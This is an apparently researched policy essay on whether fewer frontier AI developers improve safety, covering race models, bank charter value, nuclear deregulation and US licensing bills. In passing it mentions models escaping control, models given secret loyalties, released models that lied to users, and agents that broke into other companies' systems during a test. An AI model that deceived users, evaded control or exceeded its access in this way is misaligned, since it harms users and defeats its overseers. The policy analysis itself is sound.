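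More teams can reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that precautions only slow a team down, and that nobody outside the winning team checks its work. They also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops that last assumption. Its race has many rounds, and a developer that cuts corners risks losing only its own gains, so it has a private reason to be careful. Assuming that only the careless developer loses is reasonable for a faulty product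 that drives customers away, but not for a model that escapes its developer's control.

Real people may also respond to a race differently from the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. So two developers are enough for a dangerous race, at least in a laboratory.

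### Fewer racers or a speed limit

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers the most direct academic support for a smaller market. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model with two players.

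Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This is close to a case for a government-mandated oligopoly. But in the same model, adding a developer is sometimes better, if it is a public one that puts safety before speed, because private firms may respond by slowing down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares reducing the number of developers with limiting their speed. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster brings profits sooner and improves the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research.

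A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. With Gan's figures, each of three developers would require a reduction of 8.3 per cent a month, while an industry acting together would require 0.25 per cent.

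| Market | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other probabilities depend on it. If Gan assumes 25 per cent instead, the speed limit on all three developers brings the risk down to 3.8 per cent. Comparing the rows is more useful than any single figure. Removing one of the three developers lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while the speed limit lowers it by 69. Setting N = 1 in the formula gives the same pace as the speed limit, because a single developer has no rival to beat and bears the whole risk to the industry. A monopoly and an enforced limit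 on three companies are therefore equally safe in this model.

The limit would be hard to enforce, because a developer that secretly broke it would gain on its rivals. One developer slowing down alone would reduce the risk only to 57 per cent. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace.

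Gan's results also suggest that excluding followers could make the leaders race harder, because followers who quickly compete away a leader's profits shrink the prize for winning. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the risk with three developers drops to 49 per cent, slightly less than with two developers and the larger prize. In the extreme case, where every developer publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. However, the model leaves out foreign rivals, and a follower with a dangerous AI system of its own would add a risk that the smaller prize might not offset.

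Two rivals may also hold back without a monopoly or a law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous, but firms need that knowledge to hold each other to an agreement.

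### What a licence is worth to its holder

Banking economists have an argument for fewer firms that does not depend on a race. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable because it lets the bank earn future profits. This charter value gives the owners something to lose. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used charter value to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the 1980s. The insurance had always tempted banks to gamble, because the insurer paid if they lost. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced charter values, so banks had less reason to resist that temptation, and they took on riskier assets and held less capital.

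Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz modeled the idea formally in 2000. In their model, banks bid against one another for deposits and compete away the profits that would have kept them prudent. Later studies have found mixed evidence on whether low charter values lead banks to take more risk.

An AI licence could work in the same way. Let V be the value of the licence and p the added chance of losing it because of a shortcut. A company that cares only about money takes the shortcut if the gain exceeds pV. If V is $10 billion and p is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million. If competition cuts V to $2 billion, the expected loss falls to $100 million. A company that could save $300 million by skipping safety tests would run them in the first case and skip them in the second.

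This deterrent fails if a company becomes too important to close. The probability p is the chance that the regulator discovers the shortcut, multiplied by the chance that it then revokes the licence. Suppose mergers raise V to $100 billion, but hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to depend on the company, so p falls to 0.1 per cent. Then pV is $100 million, no more than for the company with the $2 billion licence. The deterrent weakens whenever p shrinks by a larger factor than V grows.

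A regulator can close one of three developers more easily than it can close the only one, because customers can switch to the other two. People who lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 could still use a strong model from OpenAI or Google. The charter-value argument therefore favours having a few firms over having either many or only one.

Frontier developers may already have plenty to lose, judging by how much investors have put into them. If Anthropic's position is worth even $100 billion, a 5 per cent chance of losing it would outweigh any gain of less than $5 billion. A regulator could probably increase deterrence more cheaply by raising the chance of a penalty (p), through inspections and lesser penalties such as suspending a single model, than by raising the value of a developer's position (V). Raising V would mean higher prices for customers, and a more profitable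 market would also give developers more to gain from a shortcut.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power provides some evidence on whether market pressure makes operators careless. From the late 1990s, many American electricity markets opened to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years. As an invented example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.2 a year.

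Hausman examined several measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants generated more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), she attributes the improvement to the profits an owner can lose. A safety incident can shut a plant for a long time, and an owner that sells at market prices then loses profits on top of the cost of repairs. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to worry about a shutdown.

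The size of the improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai's result gives no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, but because no meltdowns occurred, it cannot rule out a change in the chance of one.

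The study is only indirect evidence about the number of firms. The reactor sales removed price regulation, changed the owners and gathered reactors into larger fleets, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate in the data. The more useful lesson for AI is that competition need not reduce safety when an accident would deprive the operator of revenue. That threat is weaker for AI developers than for reactor operators, because developers have released flawed models without having to keep them off the market for months.

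### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is one of the fullest comparisons of a single developer with several. It defines centralisation as merging the West's AGI projects or closing all but the leader, with substantial US government involvement.

A single project would have no Western rival to beat. Davidson and Hadshar still expect the gain in safety to be limited, because teams within a project can race one another and because regulation could slow several companies too. Rivals can also compete on safety by examining one another's models, publishing safety research to look responsible, or selling a safer product. Selling a product on its safety only works if customers can tell which products are safer. The Civitas Institute, an American research institute, lists this as a condition for a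 competitive market to work, and thinks disclosure laws such as California's are helping.

The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response or blockade Taiwan, and bureaucracy could slow the merged project. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find stopping it politically hard.

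Planning security against theft is easier for a single project, which has fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and thieves might start earlier. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter supposed that an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model, or a 33 per cent chance against each of three projects if it divided its effort among them. With three projects, the attacker would have a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.67³) of getting at least one model. Hadshar and Davidson argued that the government could probably protect between two and five projects well enough. A merged project might also employ 1,000 people where three companies had employed 300 in total, which would give spies more opportunities.

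Davidson and Hadshar oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would be far more powerful than any one of several competing projects and have closer ties to the government, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Its leaders could more easily give a model secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards their own interests, because fewer outside experts would be able to detect them. The government could require the project to sell access and accept checks on its power, but officials can repeal such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to survive. People who run a project without rivals are also freer to ignore customers, critics and their own staff, so good intentions are a weak safeguard.

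They tentatively guess that centralisation would do more harm than good, though they consider the overall effect very unclear. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and someone who thought it much higher could reasonably conclude the opposite. They expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the choice between one project and several.

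### One bad project or one good one

The best reply in the discussion compares AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Each project draws an AI that may be safe or may pursue goals its developers did not intend. If attacking is easier than defending, one unsafe AI can do more harm than several safe ones can prevent. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an unsafe AI, the chance of at least one is 5 per cent with one project, 14 per cent with three and 26 per cent with six. This argument applies even if developers are not racing each other.

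One author replied that a single good project might rescue the rest. It could solve the safety problem and share the solution, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that careful development can make money. The author thought five projects, two of which had found a solution, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of finding it. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and later pointed out that several had released models that plainly lied to users. Many customers, including the commenter, had switched to these models because they were more capable. The author accepted the point and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

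Both arguments depend on how different the projects are. If every developer uses much the same methods, a flaw in one model is probably in all of them. Extra projects then add less risk than the urn suggests, but they are also less likely to find a solution that the others missed.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this similarity with a model of two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first. If being first brings a large enough advantage, both may release too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. If the advantage is small, each may wait for the other to discover whether the technology is safe. In the model, releasing two technologies is at least as good for society as releasing one, and strictly better unless the two carry identical risks or the tests are perfect. But the firms can also withdraw an unsafe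 system after one period, so this result offers little reassurance about an AI that nobody can switch off, a case the urn describes better.

Another commenter thought the essay had missed the main benefit of a single project, that it would greatly slow progress and leave more time for safety research. In the discussion of nuclear fusion that followed, one participant argued that government funding had concentrated on a single reactor design, the tokamak, and left better alternatives underfunded. Another replied that the magnets and electronics for a working reactor did not yet exist. If the first participant was right, a merged AI project would slow progress by abandoning other approaches, some of which might have been safer.

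### Supervision, variety and spare suppliers

A small market is easier to supervise. A regulator with 30 specialists can assign ten to each of three developers, but only five to each of six. Agreements are also easier, since three developers form only three pairs that must trust each other, while six form fifteen. These gains shrink quickly as the number of developers falls. Going from six to three removes twelve pairs, but going from two to one removes only one.

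The losses are largest when the number of developers falls to one. A regulator can judge whether a safety test is practical by seeing whether another company already runs it, but with one developer it has to rely on that developer's word. Former employees and rival researchers who understand the technology also become scarce. Choi and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used system could disrupt finance or health care everywhere at once. A second supplier would at least give customers an alternative. A market of two or three developers keeps some of these protections if the companies don't all copy the same methods or agree not to criticise one another.

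The case for reducing the number of developers is strongest where a government cannot enforce a limit on how fast all of them train their models. If inspectors can verify each company's pace, such a limit gives most of the safety benefit without closing any company down. Otherwise, having fewer companies to watch may be the next best option, which is one reason to consider a licence that only a few can obtain.

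An American cap would not end the international race either. American developers lead Chinese developers by about three months, and if they slowed down by more than that, they would have to expect Chinese developers to pass them, no matter how few American companies held a licence.

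## How a licence to build or release frontier AI works

How far a licence narrows the market for AI depends on which models need permission, whether a developer must get it before training or only before release, what the tests are, who runs them, and what a developer can do about a refusal. Dozens of companies could hold licences if the test is clear and appeals are quick, but a vague test with no deadline might leave only two.

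Among the main American laws and proposals on frontier AI, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require developers to get permission to build and release a model. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the evaluators who check the largest developers. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits. Anthropic (2026) published its own framework in June, with several options for stopping a dangerous model.

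| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Developer's duty at or before release | Who can stop a model as too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Bill, introduced September 2026 | Systems at or above 10^25 operations | Submit a plan, hold a charter, get final approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Publish a report on the model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
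| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Systems above 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department tests | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations from developers with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Test the model and publish the results | An agency or a court, under some options |
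| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | None; early government access is voluntary | Nobody, under the order itself |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on the model | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Have a published safety framework | Nobody |
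| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Have a published safety framework | Nobody |

### Where the laws and bills stand

The three state laws are the only statutes in the table. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

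The federal bills will lapse unless both chambers pass them before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) notes that the act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, four of whom sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since 23 July, when the House referred the bill to that committee and one other. For Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

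Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill is gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations the week the bill was introduced that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

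The FRONTIER Act would also preempt much of the state legislation, meaning that federal law would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing new. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals.

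### Which models need permission

Most of these texts use a compute threshold, the number of training operations (FLOP) above which a rule applies. This lets a developer tell before training whether the rule will apply. Whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations matters a great deal to a newcomer. To use round figures for illustration, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the smaller training run costs about $14 million and the larger about $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would therefore apply to a newcomer training at the scale OpenAI reached more than three years ago.

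Thresholds based on revenue and spending can spare such a newcomer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is large if over 36 months it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and only very large ones must hire a licensed evaluator. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is broadly true of the heavier duties, but a smaller developer above 10^26 operations would still have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

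The bill counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not count. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, since either high revenue or high spending is enough. That seems the better rule for safety, and it would hardly hurt competition, because anyone who can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety report.

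Thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A later entrant that trained only that model would have no obligations under the Act, even if the model were as dangerous as those the Act covers now. Wilkins reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead let the new department adjust the threshold as the technology advances, so a newcomer could not be sure when it raised money whether it would need a permit.

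A test of what the model can do would avoid both problems, and Anthropic suggests adding such a test as training gets cheaper. But developers learn a model's abilities only during or after training, so they would not know before training whether they needed permission.

### Permission to train or permission to release

A release licence lets officials examine a finished model, but by then the developer has already paid to train it. If training cost $140 million and the chance of refusal were one in five, a newcomer would face an expected loss of $28 million before making its first sale. A large developer would face the same chance of refusal but could keep selling its older models while it fixed the new one.

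A training licence spares developers that loss. However, officials have no model to test before training, so they must judge the applicant's plans, security and record, which gives established developers an advantage. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use both kinds of permission. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans before development and then need final approval before public release.

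The bill would first pause the development of advanced systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, nobody could train a new competitor to the leading models. If the leading companies could keep selling their existing models, the pause would protect their position while it lasted. The bill's sponsors accept a slower industry for the sake of safety, but they could reduce this advantage to the leading companies by giving the department a deadline.

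A release licence also doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test in July 2026, so a rule that applied only to public release would have come too late to prevent it. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and the evaluators of very large developers would examine internal use as well as public products.

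One clause of the Act would require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. They would pay a fee and file a statement giving only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Although this resembles a training licence, officials would have no power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe, so the requirement would keep nobody out of the market.

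### The tests and the people who judge them

How broadly a test is written can matter more than whether the law formally requires permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems with certain warning signs, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Any model that can write convincing fiction can also deceive people, so a literal reading of the second item might ban every current chatbot. The department would have to set a threshold for deception, and that threshold would largely determine how many companies stayed in business.

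Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include a system that could match humans across a broad range of tasks. Stan reports that the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. A model as good as a competent professional at everything would fall under the first definition but not the second.

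The FRONTIER Act would instead have an evaluator judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model assisted with weapons, committed a crime unsupervised or escaped control. The test sets no limit on the risk, so a model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion.

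That test could favour a company with hundreds of millions of customers, because the company can point to larger benefits than a newcomer with an identical model. More customers also mean more chances of misuse, which would offset some of the advantage. Newcomers would seldom face the test anyway, because it applies only to very large developers.

Officials would license private evaluators to run the assessments. Evaluators would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and have adequate methods. An evaluator would see a developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the evaluator would then have a week to give an opinion on the developer's answer. The Act itself sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations, though doing so can lead to an emergency order.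 If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A shortage of evaluators would not delay new models, because developers could release them without waiting for these reports. If releases needed prior approval, the same shortage would create a queue, which would hurt a company with one model more than a company with ten. Very large developers would have to hire an evaluator starting one year after the government licenses the first one that has room for a client. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so this requirement might not take effect until about 18 months after the bill became law.

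The Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This should attract more evaluators to a field that has few, but it removes one reason for them to be careful. The main remaining sanction is losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models an evaluator had verified proved unsafe, unless the evaluator had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. Developers would still choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

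S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and, according to CongressDocket, send developers formal reports on the risks it found. Developers would have to take part and hand over information. Under the text on congress.wiki, a developer that released an advanced system without meeting these obligations would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer could still release a model that did very badly in the tests, so the bill would make testing compulsory without requiring a licence.

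### Refusal, penalties and appeal

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a developer may not release an advanced model until the department approves it, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. Individuals who violate it could get up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on working in the industry, and Sanders and Casar's early summary lists the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

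The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models by default, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in an emergency, when the Secretary could skip this step. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

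These time limits make it hard for an official to close a company by inaction. But the appeal offers less protection than it appears to, because the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department would review its own order. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Forty-five days is about half of the 93-day lead that closed models had over the best open-weight model in early December, so a developer could lose much of its advantage to a mistaken order, and a start-up with one product might go out of business.

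The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

The Act's ordinary fines, of up to $1 million a day for each violation, would have little effect on the biggest developers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. For a developer that had only just qualified as large, with $50 million of revenue over three years, one day's fine could equal three weeks of revenue. Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with worldwide revenue would deter large companies more and threaten small ones less. Breaking an emergency order can bring civil fines of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation is wilful, up to ten years in prison.

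Anthropic leaves open who should have the final say. In its main option, an agency could act if a developer did not publish the required reports, used an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already on sale. Lawmakers could require the agency to get a court's approval and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. That would protect a newcomer from a hostile official but leave the public dependent on the evaluators' judgement.

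### The June order and the takedown of Anthropic's models

On paper, the executive order of 2 June 2026 does not require anyone to get permission. The text in the Federal Register directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and help choose the trusted partners that get early access to it. According to CIO Dive, an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

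Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", as reported in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray observed in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was voluntary in form but set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

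The takedown of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June relied on a different power, export controls. Two days later, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street called this use of the controls "arbitrary, unexplained" and predicted that it would make companies delay new models (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). Their objection is more persuasive because they disagree with much of what Anthropic wants from regulation.

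The order's promise not to create a licence did not prevent the takedown. That promise covers only one section of the order, and export controls are based on other laws. Section 5 preserves departments' existing powers and states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not have relied on the promise in a lawsuit.

Some people call these arrangements a licence without rules, and the rules are missing. The test is classified, and the order does not state what result would make a model too dangerous or provide an appeal. However, a developer that releases a model without asking does not break the order, and officials have to find some other legal power to stop it. The arrangement is therefore less like a licence than a veto that the government may or may not use. But after June a careful company would want to ask first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.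 For a large developer with a billion-dollar model at stake, the arrangement then differs little from a licence in practice.

A newcomer might find a published licence with strict conditions easier to deal with than this secrecy, because it could read the conditions.

The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of power by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the procedure. But the limit would cover only restrictions made because of such a risk. An administration could still say that it was restricting a model to keep the technology from a foreign rival, and the developer would have to persuade a court that the real reason was the risk of catastrophe.

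### Open-weight and foreign models

A licence can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a substantial change to a model, so the developer would have to assess the risks again and publish a new report. An emergency order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would include many distilled copies. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

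The Act is also unclear about small companies that adapt large open-weight models. It adds the computation used in fine-tuning to that used in the original training run. On one reading, a start-up that spent $10,000 fine-tuning a model already above the threshold would become a frontier developer. It would not have to undergo audits or pay fees, but it would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Legislators could settle the matter by adding a sentence stating that only the company that did most of the training counts as the developer.

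The Act covers foreign developers that do business with Americans. It would probably apply to a Chinese company that published weights Americans could download, but American officials could not inspect the company's offices or easily collect a fine. They could put pressure on American companies that host the model or sell access to it. This would keep most businesses from using an unlicensed model, but it would hardly affect a criminal running the model on a few rented chips.

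An American licence therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability more than it prevents it. If Chinese developers keep publishing weights, the delay is about as long as their lag behind American ones, which during 2026 was roughly three months in general ability and more than six months in hacking. Six months may be enough to fix many of the security flaws that a new model can find. It would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare.

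To deal with this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. The White House plan, by contrast, would exempt cheaper open models from review. The exemption is good for competition, but it leaves out the models that the government would find hardest to control later.

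### Whether licensing is feasible

The best-known academic case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences to develop or release frontier models. They also warned that such rules could reduce competition and invite regulatory capture.

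Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They said that falling training costs would let more and more people build capable models, and that a government could stop them all only through very intrusive surveillance. They also thought a market of a few licensed companies would be fragile, because many products would share the same flaws. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets.

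Their first objection is weaker for frontier models than it was in 2023, but still strong for models slightly behind the frontier. At the rate assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 chips for more than three months. Few companies own that many, and a government could monitor them without watching everyone's computer. But if the required computation fell threefold a year, the same ability would need only about 3,300 chips after two years. A regulator could control the first model with a given ability, but would find it steadily harder to control later models that match it. A licence would therefore delay the spread of an ability, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra time.

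Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objects to licensing AI, drawing on his experience as a licensor. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he recalls that the FCC administered more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters were supposed to serve the public in return, but over time they persuaded officials to weaken or drop many of those duties. The licences then mainly protected their holders from competition.

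This is a serious warning about what happens to the conditions of a licence, but radio is a poor guide to how many companies would hold AI licences. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a radio licence has to exclude other broadcasters. Any number of companies can train models without interfering with each other, so an AI law could license everyone who passed the test. The number would fall only if the law capped it or made the test too expensive.

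Wheeler also expected freely available models to produce "pirate AI", like the unlicensed radio stations that his agency used to shut down. One was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Enforcement would probably be harder for AI than for radio, because inspectors can trace a pirate station's signal, while a person can run a downloaded model without transmitting anything. This objection still holds, and none of the American bills deals with it well.

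He himself preferred standards that apply to everyone, enforced by a new agency. The FCC already does something similar with electronic products. The toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, emits a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits on interference. The FCC limited only the signal and left the toy's design to its maker. Safety tests for AI could work similarly if officials could specify what a dangerous model does as precisely as engineers can measure a radio signal, but they can't do so yet.

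## How compliance costs can shut out smaller developers

Standards that apply to every developer, such as those Wheeler prefers, can be harder for small developers to afford. A safety report requires much the same lawyers and engineers whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's income. A large developer also pays, but it may still benefit if the rule weakens its competitors more.

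### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how a company can profit by increasing its competitors' costs. The paper compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the profits come later, if at all. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, because rivals with higher costs sell less even if they stay in business. A compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

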